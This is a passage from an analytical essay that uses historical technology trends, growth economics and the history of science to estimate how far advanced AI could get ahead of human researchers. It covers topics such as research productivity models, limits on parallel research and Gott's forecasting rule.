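where *v* is the launch speed and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The shortest Atlantic crossing is about 1,600 miles, which requires a launch speed of about 5 kilometres a second and gives a speed over the ground of about 7,000 knots. The fastest aircraft in the group's record of Atlantic crossings up to then managed 288 knots. Any missile that could cross the ocean in the 1950s was therefore bound to break the record by an enormous margin. The Soviet R-7, which first flew successfully in August 1957, travelled at about 10,000 knots.

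Neither case required a sudden improvement in aircraft or rockets. Grace points out that someone who had noticed rocket speeds climbing faster than aircraft speeds could have predicted the missile jump. The size of such a jump depends on how far the newer technology has overtaken the older one by the time it can compete.

AI could make a similar jump. An AI that can do nine-tenths of a job may be worth little if a person has to supervise all of it, but a modest improvement could let it take over the whole job. The number of jobs AI could finish alone would then jump, even if its separate skills had improved steadily. The AI's lead over people would depend on how good it was at the nine-tenths it could already do.

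### After the jump

The tallest structures took about seven thousand years to grow from 5 metres to 13. The Pyramid of Djoser was 62.5 metres tall, and within about a century Egyptian builders had reached 146.5. Nobody built anything taller until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311, nearly four thousand years later, or more than a fifth taller until the Eiffel Tower in 1889.

Other jumps began a period of faster progress. The record temperature for superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance, rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the discovery of YBa2Cu3O7 and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Grace found a sharp change of pace in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15 at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She warns that this was a quick count. If the count holds up, a jump is a reason to expect more fast progress, although that progress can stop, as it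 did with the pyramids.

Part of the difference may come from what caused the jump. Korzekwa notes that many records for tall structures and large ships seem to have been set because someone had the money and desire to build something big with known methods. Such records may stop once nobody wants to pay for them. YBa2Cu3O7, by contrast, belonged to a new family of materials, and researchers exploring that family found better ones within a year or so. There are too few cases to make this a rule, but it may help to ask whether a sudden advance in AI came from a new method or from one unusually large budget.

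### How far to trust the sample

The researchers searched for jumps, so they found more than a random sample would contain. AI Impacts calls its results a "loose upper bound" on how often similar trends jump, though it could have missed some jumps because it examined certain trends for only part of their history. Sempere saw the same problem in his own work. He had looked at the Great Eastern because someone told him it was surprising, and he thought going through lists of the branches of engineering and science would be a better way to find out how often jumps occur.

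The cases also overlap. The 63 events produced 88 discontinuities because the researchers often measured one event in several ways. The Pyramid of Djoser, for example, appears three times, under slightly different definitions of the tallest structure. Structure heights and ship sizes together account for about half of the 88. The annual rate also depends on the averaging method. The 0.1% figure is the average of the separate trends' rates, but pooling the years from all the trends gave a rate of only about 0.02%, because a few ancient records contribute thousands of years with hardly any data.

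The number of discontinuities in a trend seems to depend heavily on what the trend measures. Sixteen trends track product features that are useful but are not the product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship. These averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. Six trends track something closer to a product's main purpose, such as the amount of cotton a worker can clean, and had two discontinuities in total, neither large. The three that track overall value, including cost, had none.

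The numbers are small, and Grace adds that value is hard to measure, so the researchers could have missed jumps in it. But the pattern matters for the capability gap because a superintelligence would have to lead in overall performance at nearly every kind of thinking, and a jump in one feature is a poor precedent for that. Only two of the trends, image recognition and chess, concerned AI itself, and neither jumped by as much as ten years.

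The reader who disagreed about nuclear weapons also objected to the whole approach, arguing that someone can always find a measure and a period that make a change look smooth. The reader wrote that if AI became vastly more capable in a very short time and humanity survived, an economics blogger would presumably draw a curve to show that each program had been only slightly better than the one before. Korzekwa replied that he was describing what usually happens and was not claiming a law.

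The objection is good, and it applies equally to people who look for jumps. The researchers knew this and tried to avoid measures that would jump for uninteresting reasons; their example was the weekly rate of seltzer deliveries to Grace's street around the time her household found the cheapest shop. The best protection is to choose the measure before looking at the history, but the researchers mostly couldn't, because they had to use whatever data existed.

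### Ahead of a trend and ahead of rivals

The number of years a jump puts a technology ahead of its earlier trend depends heavily on how slow that trend was, so it can be a misleading measure of the kind of technological lead in the medieval analogy. When Rouen Cathedral became the tallest structure standing in 1876, it was less than four metres taller than the previous one and shorter than some earlier towers that had fallen. It still counts as more than a century ahead, because the record had barely moved. In 1957 a research rocket released metal pellets that were 864,000 kilometres from Earth a day later, more than twice as far away as the Moon. They count as only 35 years ahead, because rockets were already improving so fast. In a field that doubled its performance every year, a jump as large as the one from the best chemical explosive to the atomic bomb would count as about eleven years.

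These numbers also do not measure how long rivals took to catch up. The Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of the exponential trend, but another shipyard launched a longer ship 41 years later, in 1899. The George Washington Bridge was more than a century ahead and held its record for six years, until the Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1937. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States had supposedly moved 7,000 years ahead.

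The calculation assumes that everyone else carries on at the old pace. But people who learn that something is possible try to copy it, and general progress may speed up anyway. So if AI had done a thousand years of work in some field, people would not necessarily need a thousand years to catch up. They might need very little time if they could read and use its results, but they could stay behind for much longer if the results were secret or too difficult to follow.

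Even a lasting lead on one measure can leave a technology behind on others. In *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares make the general complaint that the height of a trend line does not tell you what happens in the world when the line gets there. The steamship Great Eastern took in $120,000 on its first American voyage instead of the $700,000 its owners had expected, and when a rock tore its hull, no dry dock in the United States was big enough to repair it. The Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris from 75 miles away, fired a small shell, wore out its barrels quickly and could not reliably hit anything smaller than a city.

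Korzekwa thinks the first version of a new technology is almost always terrible because its designers give up everything else to achieve one thing. An aircraft built to make the first ocean crossing, for example, carries fuel instead of bombs. His clearest exception is the atomic bomb, which was a working weapon from the start. Because uranium and plutonium were very scarce and the war was urgent, its designers solved most of the practical problems before they tested anything.

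## Turning AI research labour into years of progress

AI Impacts measured a technological lead by how long an old trend would have taken to reach the same point. Forecasters can also estimate how much research AI could do and how many years people would have needed to get the same results. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) take this approach in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They think that roughly a thousand times more research effort would produce over a century of technological progress in a decade, and that AI will probably supply that effort once it matches human researchers.

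One thought experiment illustrates the speed by replaying history after 1925 at ten times the actual pace. The first astronauts walk on the Moon in mid-1929, about 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first atomic test, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours.

Economists' data show that the same amount of thinking has yielded steadily less progress over time, whereas the medieval analogy assumes that the yield is constant.

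### Ideas cost more than they used to

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) compares the growth of technologies with the research effort behind them. Its best-known example is the computer chip. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, but keeping up that pace came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity, the growth in technology per unit of research effort, had therefore fallen to less than an eighteenth of its earlier level.

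They found falling research productivity in many other industries and products too. MacAskill and Moorhouse summarise their data as showing that the effective number of researchers in the whole economy rose about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020, while the pace of progress stayed roughly constant. The usual explanation is that people find the easy ideas first.

As *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out, progress can speed up in calendar time even as advances get harder, if the total amount of research work grows faster than the work each advance needs. Human researchers have roughly kept pace with the rising difficulty. With AI, the amount of work might grow faster than the difficulty, and the model that MacAskill and Moorhouse use gives an idea of how much faster.

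### The model

Their equation is a standard one in growth economics. With units chosen so that no constant is needed, it reads:

growth rate of *A* = *S*^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*)

*A* is the level of technology and *S* is research effort. *λ* captures the loss from duplicated work. If *λ* is 1, doubling research effort doubles the growth rate of technology. If *λ* is 0.75, multiplying effort by 100 multiplies the growth rate by only about 32. *β* captures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

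MacAskill and Moorhouse follow Bloom and his co-authors in using *λ* = 0.75 and *β* = 2.4. If *λ* is 1, the same history implies a *β* of 3.1. With either pair of values, maintaining the same growth rate takes about nine times as much effort each time technology doubles.

Research effort has grown by about 4% a year. If that continues, technology growth settles at *λ* × 4% / *β*, or 1.25% a year with the paper's values. A century at this rate, which is the paper's definition of a century of progress, multiplies productivity by about 3.5.

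The research effort needed for that century of progress depends on *λ*. If *λ* is 1, years of research simply add up. Over a century of continuous 4% growth, effort reaches 55 times today's level, and the total work done equals about 1,340 years of today's effort. Doing it all in ten years takes about 134 times today's effort throughout the decade. If *λ* is lower, compressing the work into a decade wastes more of it, so the multiple is larger.

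| *λ* | Years to make a century of progress with effort fixed at today's level | Multiple of today's effort needed to make it in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,340 | 134 |
| 0.75 | 636 | 254 |
| 0.5 | 320 | 1,020 |

*β* does not affect these figures. In the model, each year of research adds *S*^*λ* to a running total, and the level of technology depends only on that total. A high *β* means a century's worth of research yields less technology, but the yield is the same whether the work takes a hundred years or ten.

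With the paper's own value of *λ*, 254 times today's effort would be enough if it were available from the first day. MacAskill and Moorhouse give larger figures, "600 or more" and "roughly 1,000x", because they count the total increase by the end of a decade in which effort about doubles every year. By the same arithmetic, effort that starts at today's level and doubles every year for ten years produces about 81 years of progress, so their thousandfold figure is slightly low but of the right order of magnitude.

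They also give a reason to think AI might need less. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), whom they cite, argue that about half of the apparent loss from duplicated work comes from a fall in researchers' average ability, because the most able people go into research first. Copies of an AI would not get less able as their number grew, so *λ* could be closer to 1 for them. But identical copies may be more likely than people to have the same idea.

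### What a year of progress means

"A century of progress" is ambiguous because the size of AI's lead depends on how fast people would have advanced without it. They would need a hundred years to reach the same technology if human research effort kept growing at 4% a year, but between 320 and 1,340 years, depending on *λ*, if it stayed at today's level. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that population growth, now about 1% a year and falling, ultimately limits growth in the number of researchers. A "century" of AI progress could therefore put AI several centuries ahead of people working without it.

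Longer leads, however, require far more research effort. In the model, each further tenfold increase in effort adds only about 58 years of progress, the time effort takes to grow tenfold at 4% a year. A thousand years of progress in a decade would take around 10^18 times today's effort. In the paper's aggressive scenario for the decade after AI matches human researchers, AI research effort grows 25-fold every year, which by the same arithmetic yields about 660 years of progress.

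The past thousand years of progress took far less research. If research effort had always grown at 4% a year, all the research ever done would add up to 25 years of research at today's level. The true total is presumably higher, since effort grew more slowly in earlier centuries and nobody counted the farmers and millwrights who did much of the inventing. But it was probably small by modern standards, and a large AI workforce could match it quickly.

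This is a problem for the medieval analogy. An AI could easily do as much research as was done in a thousand past years without producing as much change, because the easy ideas have already been found. With *λ* = 1 and *β* = 3.1, repeating the whole 25-year total of research would raise productivity by only about a quarter.

### Could so many researchers work at once?

Supplying research effort looks easier than turning it into progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in early 2025 that the cost of running a model of given ability was falling about tenfold a year, while the computing power available to run models was growing about 2.5-fold. Together these would let the number of AI researchers grow 25-fold a year. Counted in doublings, that is about 80 times as fast as human research effort grows. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a figure of 600 because they compare annual percentage increases,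 2,400% for AI and 4% for humans.

In the conservative scenario of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, growth in AI research labour falls to fivefold a year. That is still a ten-million-fold increase over the decade and, by the paper's calculation, more than three hundred years of progress. (Elsewhere the paper puts the low end at ten billion.) The web version adds that larger training runs might yield less and less impressive results. But growth could fall well short of these figures and still be enough, since the paper's argument needs only a thousandfold increase.

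The weaker assumption is that *λ* stays the same however many researchers there are. Nobody has observed a research workforce growing even a thousandfold in a decade. In a footnote, the paper considers a harsher rule, suggested by the economist Phil Trammell, in which growth rises with the logarithm of effort. Under this rule, a thousandfold increase in effort makes progress about six times faster, and a ten-millionfold increase makes it only about 13 times faster, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. The paper concedes that it is then no longer clear that a century of progress would fit into a decade.

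*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) develops the objection with the example of engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they must find, install and test each improvement before starting the next round. Better tools, such as an accurate simulator of the production line, would let more people work at once, but someone has to invent those tools first.

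At any moment, there is a limit to how much research effort people or AIs can use productively. Whether automated research causes a technological explosion depends partly on how fast that limit rises, which Trammell says researchers have barely studied. He still expects an explosion, and thinks AIs may be much easier to coordinate than people because they can share code, results and context instantly. But he suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

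A different limit applies while some research tasks still need people. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives the most research that unlimited computing power could support:

maximum research capacity = *L* / (1 − *α*)^(1/(1 − *σ*))

Here *L* is the human workforce, *α* is the share of tasks AI can do, and *σ*, between 0 and 1, measures how far extra work on one task can make up for a shortage on another. If *σ* is 0.5 and AI can do 90% of the tasks, the maximum is 100 times what the people could do alone, rising to about 1,100 times if AI can do 97%. So an AI that could do nearly all of a researcher's job might still not produce a century of progress in a decade, and a small increase in the share of tasks it could do might then matter more than another million copies of it.

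### Thinking and experiments

All of this treats progress as a product of research labour, but much research consists of waiting. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his blog The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly uses "thinkism" to mean the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. He argues that nobody can work out how cells age from the published research alone, because the necessary data do not exist yet. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and a cell's metabolism cannot be sped up. He also argues that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

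Kelly expects AI to speed up science significantly, but he doubts that simulation can remove the delay. He argues that a simulation runs faster than the real process only because it leaves something out, and that someone still has to test it against the real process, which runs no faster than before. This is true, but leaving things out is often harmless. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead with models that omit almost everything about the Moon, because they know which details matter. Biologists mostly do not know this about the human body.

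MacAskill and Moorhouse make some allowance for experiments. They treat research as 70% thinking, roughly labour's share of research spending, and 30% physical work and equipment. If the physical part does not grow, they find that a tenfold speed-up needs a jump in thinking nearly four times larger than it otherwise would, followed by growth about 43% faster. To be cautious, they raise the total required from 1,000 times today's effort to 10,000. Their equation makes the extra effort look small because it assumes that enough thinking can make up for any shortage of equipment. If some experiments have to happen one after another, no amount of thinking can make up for the time they take.

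They also argue that the slowest fields do not determine the average. A century's worth of progress could come from mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology even if medicine and particle physics stood still. But they admit in a footnote that a field's share of the economy can shrink as it improves, as farming's did. If progress came this way, AI would also be centuries ahead of humans in some fields and hardly ahead in others.

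Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, pays more attention to the obstacles. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* considers what limits the returns to intelligence. Cells, animals and machines run at their own speeds. Data may be missing, as in particle physics. Some systems are so chaotic that even a very intelligent predictor could not see far ahead. Legal rules, clinical trials and people's habits slow things down, and the laws of physics forbid some things outright. He thinks intelligence will gradually find ways around many of these limits, for example by designing better experiments, though not around the laws of physics. He guesses that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. Like the century in a decade, this is a tenfold speed-up, but he bases it on his judgement about biology rather than on growth data.

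Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* makes the opposite case to Kelly's. Its people are somewhat cleverer than real humans, and the stars above them begin to flicker, sending one bit a second. After a month and a half, people have received one picture of about four million bits. The next comes ten years later. With a decade to study each picture, the world's scientists work out much of the physics of the senders' universe from the first three. The senders turn out to be slow and rather dim, and people outwit them over half a billion years, which the senders experience as three days.

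Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. In principle, each bit of data can rule out as much as half of the remaining possibilities, so a few million bits could narrow them enormously. He claims that a superintelligence watching webcam footage of a falling apple would have thought of general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

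In Yudkowsky's story, the scientists study the first picture for years and end up with two main theories, one about a five-dimensional space and one about a grid of cells following simple rules. The first 128 bits of the second picture are enough to decide between them, and the third picture forces a major revision. So even in Yudkowsky's telling, the scientists can come up with theories by thinking, but they need new observations to choose between them. They also have a speed advantage of about 60 billion times, compared with the 10,000 times that Yudkowsky and Soares suggest for an AI. The story is good evidence that a bound on what data can reveal need not be tight, but it is fiction, and Yudkowsky decided how much information the pictures would contain.

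The AI system AlphaFold predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, and MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that laboratories would have needed 80 years and 300 billion hours of work to do what it did in one year. AlphaFold gained this huge lead on one task by extracting more from existing data, much as Yudkowsky would predict. But it learned from structures that laboratories had painstakingly measured, and its predictions leave out details that matter for designing drugs. The 80 years is also a poor measure of progress, since nobody would have paid people to measure all 200 million structures.

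### Better predictions and new theories

More research of the same kind may not produce a new theory. In *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, Alvin Djajadikerta argues that current AI is very good at prediction within existing frameworks but poorly suited to replacing them. For example, one model trained on ten million simulated solar systems predicted orbits accurately using a patchwork of regularities, without forming any representation of gravity.

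Djajadikerta's historical example is William Farr, who mapped cholera deaths in London in the mid-nineteenth century and found that they fell with height above the Thames. Farr blamed bad air collecting in low places. Djajadikerta says an AI trained on Farr's records could have predicted the next outbreak better than Farr did, but could not have discovered a waterborne microbe, because nobody had recorded one. John Snow, who did trace the disease to water, needed both the idea and new data. He used death records that Farr had compiled, but he also went from house to house asking which company supplied the water.

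A study of 41 million research papers, which Djajadikerta also cites, found that scientists who use AI publish more and are cited more, but that AI-assisted research as a whole covers a range of topics about 5% narrower. If AI draws people towards problems that already have plenty of data, adding AI labour could make *β* worse, because researchers would be concentrated on the same ideas.

This doubt about counting AI labour as ordinary research labour is reasonable, but it concerns systems trained mostly to predict existing data. Djajadikerta also describes AlphaZero, which started with only the rules of chess and found highly original strategies by playing against itself. He thinks this is difficult to repeat in science because nobody knows how to score a new theory in advance the way one can score a game. For example, Einstein's relativity and Lorentz's rival theory initially explained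 the known data about equally well.

### When the research is about AI

AI research is the field where a very large speed-up seems most likely, because its results can improve the AI systems doing the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating without any growth in human researchers or computing power. Its model resembles the one above but adds a feedback loop, in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI helps to find better algorithms.

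Cunningham and colleagues measure AI's abilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. They estimate that making algorithms 1% more efficient raises the index by about 0.065 points. They also estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, so 1% more effort eventually yields about 1% more efficiency. For the feedback loop between better AI and faster AI research to sustain itself, a 0.065-point rise must therefore add another 1% to research effort, or about 15% per point. Based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate the actual figure at about 9% per point. At that rate, each 1% gain leads to a further gain of about 0.6%, followed by smaller and smaller gains until the process dies away.

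The one-for-one return is much better than in the wider economy, where 4% annual growth in the number of researchers has accompanied about 1.25% annual growth in productivity. It is also very uncertain, since the cited estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. In a July note for METR (2026), a group that measures what AI systems can do, two members of the team called their calibration "very loose" and wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The paper adds that AI's contribution to research has been rising, so the loop could soon become strong enough.

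Direct measurements of AI's research output are only beginning. METR studied a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, METR estimated very roughly that each 1% speed-up took people 16 hours, most of it spent on ideas that did not work. AI agents had made only small contributions. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) notes that several prominent researchers think AI working by itself has so far made only the easy improvements. If so, once those run out, an hour of AI work may be worth less than an hour of human work.

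Even a loop that sustained itself might not give AI a broad lead. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help to improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the economy. AI might improve rapidly at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as optimising code, and much more slowly at everything else. They also expect spurts of progress that stall. If a program already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, no AI can more than double its speed, and the parts that AI cannot improve then limit the whole system.

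## What four centuries of science can show about the limits

Nobody knows how close science is to its maximum efficiency, so nobody can calculate how much improvement is left, as an engineer could for a program known to run at half its maximum. Systematic science, the organised and cumulative kind that works by experiment and publication, is only about 400 years old. Only one species has practised it, in one connected community whose members build on each other's results, so even a very long list of discoveries amounts to a single case.

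People use the short, four-century record of science to argue both that most knowledge is still undiscovered and that the most important discoveries have already been made. Which view is right affects the size of the capability gap, because an AI can get centuries ahead of people only if there are centuries' worth of discoveries left to make.

### Early growth under a ceiling

Many things grow exponentially at first and then level off, like bacteria in a dish that run out of food. The usual model is the logistic curve:

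level = *K* / (1 + *e*^(−*r*(*t* − *m*)))

*K* is the ceiling, *r* is the early growth rate, *t* is the date and *m* is the date at which the level reaches half the ceiling. Long before *m*, the curve almost coincides with an exponential that never levels off. Dividing the logistic curve by that exponential gives

logistic / exponential = 1 − level / *K*

The logistic curve is 1% below the exponential when it reaches 1% of its ceiling, and 10% below when it reaches 10%.

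A 10% shortfall would be hard to see even in good data, and nobody has good data on the amount of scientific knowledge, so people count papers and journals instead. Someone who measured knowledge to within 10% and saw no slowdown could infer that the ceiling was probably at least ten times the present level, but not whether it was a hundred times or a million times that level.

The slowdown could also come with little warning. A logistic curve rises from a tenth of its ceiling to half of it in about three of its early doubling times. At the 15-year doubling time that Hanson gave for scientific journals, that would take less than fifty years.

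Falling research productivity is not necessarily the start of such a slowdown, because percentage growth can slow even when productivity is not approaching a ceiling. This would happen if productivity kept rising along Philippon's straight line.

### Forecasting from age alone

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott has a rule for forecasting how long something will last when only its age is known. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, a critique by the physicist Carlton Caves, recounts how Gott thought of it in 1969 at the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. Gott assumed that the timing of his visit was not special, so there was a 50% chance that it fell in the middle half of the Wall's life. At the start of that middle half, the Wall's future would be three times as long as its past, and at the end it would be a third as long. He told a friend that the Wall had an even chance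 of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it came down 20 years later.

Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, uses a 95% range, which runs from 1/39 of the past duration to 39 times it. The general formula is

probability that the future lasts at least *Y* times as long as the past = 1 / (1 + *Y*)

Gott's method predicts, with 95% confidence, that a 400-year-old science will last between about 10 and 15,600 more years, and it gives an even chance of at least another 400. Outcomes rarely fall outside ranges this wide. In 1996 Gott gave a 95% chance that the Chicago White Sox, who had last won baseball's World Series in 1917, would next win it at least two years later but before 5077. They won in 2005, within his range.

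Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, objects that Gott's assumption supports a much weaker conclusion. If you know only that something is in progress, you are equally likely to be in the first or the second half of its life. Once you know its age, your forecast should depend on how long such things usually last. Gott's rule ignores this, so it would give a 60-year-old an even chance of living to 120.

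In 1999 Caves tested the point by collecting the ages of 24 dogs that belonged to people in his department. Six were older than ten, and for each of these he offered to bet Gott $1,000, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favor, that the dog would not live to twice its age. Gott declined, and by 2008 all six dogs were dead. Gott replied that the rule applies to a dog picked at random, or to all 24 together, and that the oldest dogs are special by definition. The rule does work well on mixed groups. Gott applied it to the 313 national leaders in power on the day he published it in 1993, and by 2003 it had been right about 295 and wrong about 17, with one still undecided.

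Their positions are closer than the refused bet suggests. Caves accepts that the rule is the best available when nobody can identify any relevant time scale, and Gott accepts that records of similar cases give narrower ranges. For Bill Clinton's remaining time as president, Gott's rule gave 3 to 4,953 days, while constitutional limits and the records of earlier presidents gave 226 to 2,796 days. Clinton left after 2,795 days. No one has records of how long other species' sciences lasted, so it seems both men would allow the rule for science.

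I still would not rely much on Gott's rule here, because the present may well be a special time. Gott would not use the rule at a wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, because the guests have come to see its beginning. Similarly, people are asking how much science is left partly because they expect AI to transform it.

It is also unclear whether to measure the age of science in calendar years or in research effort. The abstract of Gott's original paper, *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993), assumes "a random intelligent observer", and most researchers who have ever lived worked recently. If research effort has grown steadily at 4% a year, as assumed earlier, all past research equals only 25 years of work at today's level. Gott's rule would then allow between about eight months and 975 years more at that level. A workforce a thousand times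 larger would do 975 years of that work in about one year.

All these figures are durations, and they don't measure how much science could eventually discover. Science could go on for 15,000 years while doing little more than refining known measurements. A war could also end it within a century, with most of nature still unexplored.

### The first species to do science

Luke Muehlhauser points out in *Superstition in Retreat*, a chapter of his online book about AI, that no species wrote novels or did science for 99.99995% of the four billion years of life on Earth. He expects the human brain to prove to be the first of many kinds of mind that can do both, ahead of the others by only a few thousand years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues similarly in *Superintelligence* (2014) that humans hold their position because they got there first, and that there is no reason to think they are especially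 well suited to it.

Muehlhauser's *Plenty of Room Above Us* gives some reasons why evolution would have stopped short of the best possible scientist. The skull has to fit through the birth canal. Neurons fire slowly, so the brain cannot quickly do any computation that needs more than about a hundred sequential steps. People also have almost no access to the workings of their own minds, so they cannot easily improve them. A machine's designers could make it as large as a building and let it edit its own programs.

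There is a good argument that better scientists than humans are possible. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the first species able to do science were also the best at it, just as it would be surprising if the first aircraft had been the best.

It is harder to estimate from the history of science how far advanced AI could outpace humans. By Gott's figures our species is about 200,000 years old, so people had brains much like ours for nearly all of that time without practising systematic science. Humans may be only barely capable of it, or any mind, however good, may have needed farming, writing and glass lenses first. The delay fits either explanation, but only the first suggests that a somewhat better mind would have done much better.

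Greater intelligence is also an advantage only where there is room to do better. A child can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, and a superintelligence could do no better than draw against that child. The argument about the first species doesn't show whether there is as little room in nature to improve on what humans can do.

### Undiscovered powers and complicated laws

The physicist Michael Nielsen thinks a great deal remains to be found in nature. In a talk about why experts disagree over the dangers of superintelligence, he says that people outside the relevant sciences may lack an expert's intuition for "how much power is latent in the world". His best example is quantum mechanics. Physicists developed it in the early twentieth century to understand matter, and it helped produce semiconductors, much of molecular biology and nuclear weapons. Even experts could misjudge what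 it made possible. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off, and said he spoke as an expert in explosives. The writer Arthur C. Clarke studied such declarations.

Nielsen expects a superintelligence to quickly discover some technologies that people might otherwise take centuries to find, or never find. He thinks physics, chemistry, economics and the difficulty of some computations would still limit its powers.

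Nuclear energy shows that competent people can overlook a vast source of power. Nineteenth-century physicists had a clue, because no fuel they knew of could have kept the Sun burning for as long as geologists thought the Earth had existed. Physicists today also have unexplained observations, such as the extra gravity they attribute to dark matter. But nobody knows whether any of these will lead to something useful, and one surprise this large in four centuries is a poor basis for predicting another.

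Nielsen makes fairly modest claims for this kind of evidence. He compares the debate about superintelligence to the early debate about global warming, in which Svante Arrhenius and Knut Ångström reached opposite conclusions because they trusted different simple models. Scientists only began to develop satisfactory models in the 1950s and 1960s.

The economist Noah Smith suggests a different reason why much may remain to be discovered. In Noahpinion's *A conversation with Claude*, he argues that human science consists of compressing nature into short formulas that people can remember and teach, such as the conservation of momentum. Nature may also contain stable, useful patterns too complicated for anyone to hold in mind or even notice. Human language seems to be one, since engineers built systems that use it fluently without writing down simple laws for how it works. Smith expects AI to find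 similar patterns in biology and materials science, but doubts that it could explain them to us.

If he is right, people's discoveries are a biased sample of what there is to discover. Someone who fishes with a coarse net catches only large fish, and would be wrong to conclude that the sea has no small ones. AlphaFold's protein predictions are consistent with this, since no short formula produces them.

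Complicated patterns can, however, cover less than a short law. Newton's law of gravity predicts the tides and the path of a cannonball as well as orbits, while the pattern found by the orbit-predicting AI in Djajadikerta's example covers only orbits. Where a short law exists, an AI that finds only the complicated pattern has found less than people did. Smith's argument therefore supports a large gap between AI and people mainly in subjects where no short law exists, and he does not claim to know how common those are.

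He also accepts that some limits apply to every kind of mind. He writes that AI will not get much further than people where they have already found most of what there is to know, and that it will have to guess, as people do, where data are scarce.

### Are the big discoveries over?

John Horgan, a science journalist, argued in *The End of Science* (1996) that scientists can make the greatest discoveries only once and have already made most of them. He had in mind discoveries like evolution, the structure of DNA, relativity, quantum mechanics and the Big Bang. He expected later scientists to fill in details, apply existing knowledge, or speculate about questions that no experiment could settle.

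People have held views like Horgan's before and been wrong, but that does not refute him. In 1894 the physicist Albert Michelson said that most of the great underlying principles of physics seemed to be firmly established. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays the following year, and relativity and quantum mechanics soon followed. But if the number of fundamental laws is finite, someone who says that we have nearly all of them will eventually be right.

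A more serious problem with using Horgan to predict a small gap is that knowing the laws is different from knowing what can be done with them, so physics could be nearly complete when engineering has barely begun. The rules of chess fit on a page and have barely changed for centuries, yet players kept getting better. Physicists found the superconductor YBa2Cu3O7 in 1987 without discovering any new fundamental law.

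In *Scientific Progress* (1978), the philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued that each round of important findings needs more powerful and more expensive equipment than the last, so effort has to grow exponentially to keep discoveries coming at a steady rate. Economists later measured a similar pattern as falling research productivity. Rescher expected discovery to slow once society could no longer afford the growing effort, but he did not expect it to stop or science to be completed. On his account, an AI workforce would help only to the extent that it could also supply the equipment.

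The largest body of data cited on this side comes from Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk, who reported in the journal Nature in 2023 that papers and patents had become less disruptive over time. They analysed almost 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents using the CD index, which measures whether later work cites a paper instead of the older work it built on, or along with it. For a given paper, it is

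CD = (*F* − *B*) / (*F* + *B* + *R*)

*F* is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *B* is the number that cite both, and *R* is the number that cite only its references. If eight later papers cite only the paper, two cite both, and ten cite only the references, the score is (8 − 2) / 20, or 0.3. A paper would score 1 if later papers cited it and none cited its references. The average score fell over the decades.

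Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, traced most of this fall to faulty database entries. If a database lists no references for a paper, *B* and *R* are both zero, so the paper gets the maximum score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it. A bug in the plotting software had left 972,161 such top-scoring papers and 142,362 patents out of the original graphs, although they still counted in the averages. Holst and colleagues checked random samples of 100 papers and 100 patents with top scores and no listed references, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have references.

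Older entries were more likely to have this fault. Suppose every correctly recorded paper scores zero, and the share of faulty entries falls from 20% to 5% as record-keeping improves. The average score then drops by three-quarters, even though science has not changed. When Holst and his co-authors removed the top-scoring entries, the decline almost disappeared for papers and became much smaller for patents. They also shuffled the citations at random while keeping each paper's number of references, and the shuffled data showed nearly the same decline as the real data.

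Park and his co-authors replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025). They reran the analysis with the critics' preferred data and measure, excluded the entries without references, and still found a decline they consider large. They added that the critics' database had three times as many of these entries as their own, and that nearly 100 studies had found declining disruptiveness, some with measures that do not use citations. Missing references cannot explain the results from those measures. So some decline is probably real, but the original graph does not reliably show how large it is.

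Even a real decline in the average would be weak evidence that discoveries are running out. The average falls if scientists publish ten times as many papers but the number of revolutionary ones stays the same. Citation habits have changed too, and longer reference lists make it more likely that a later paper will cite something from them.

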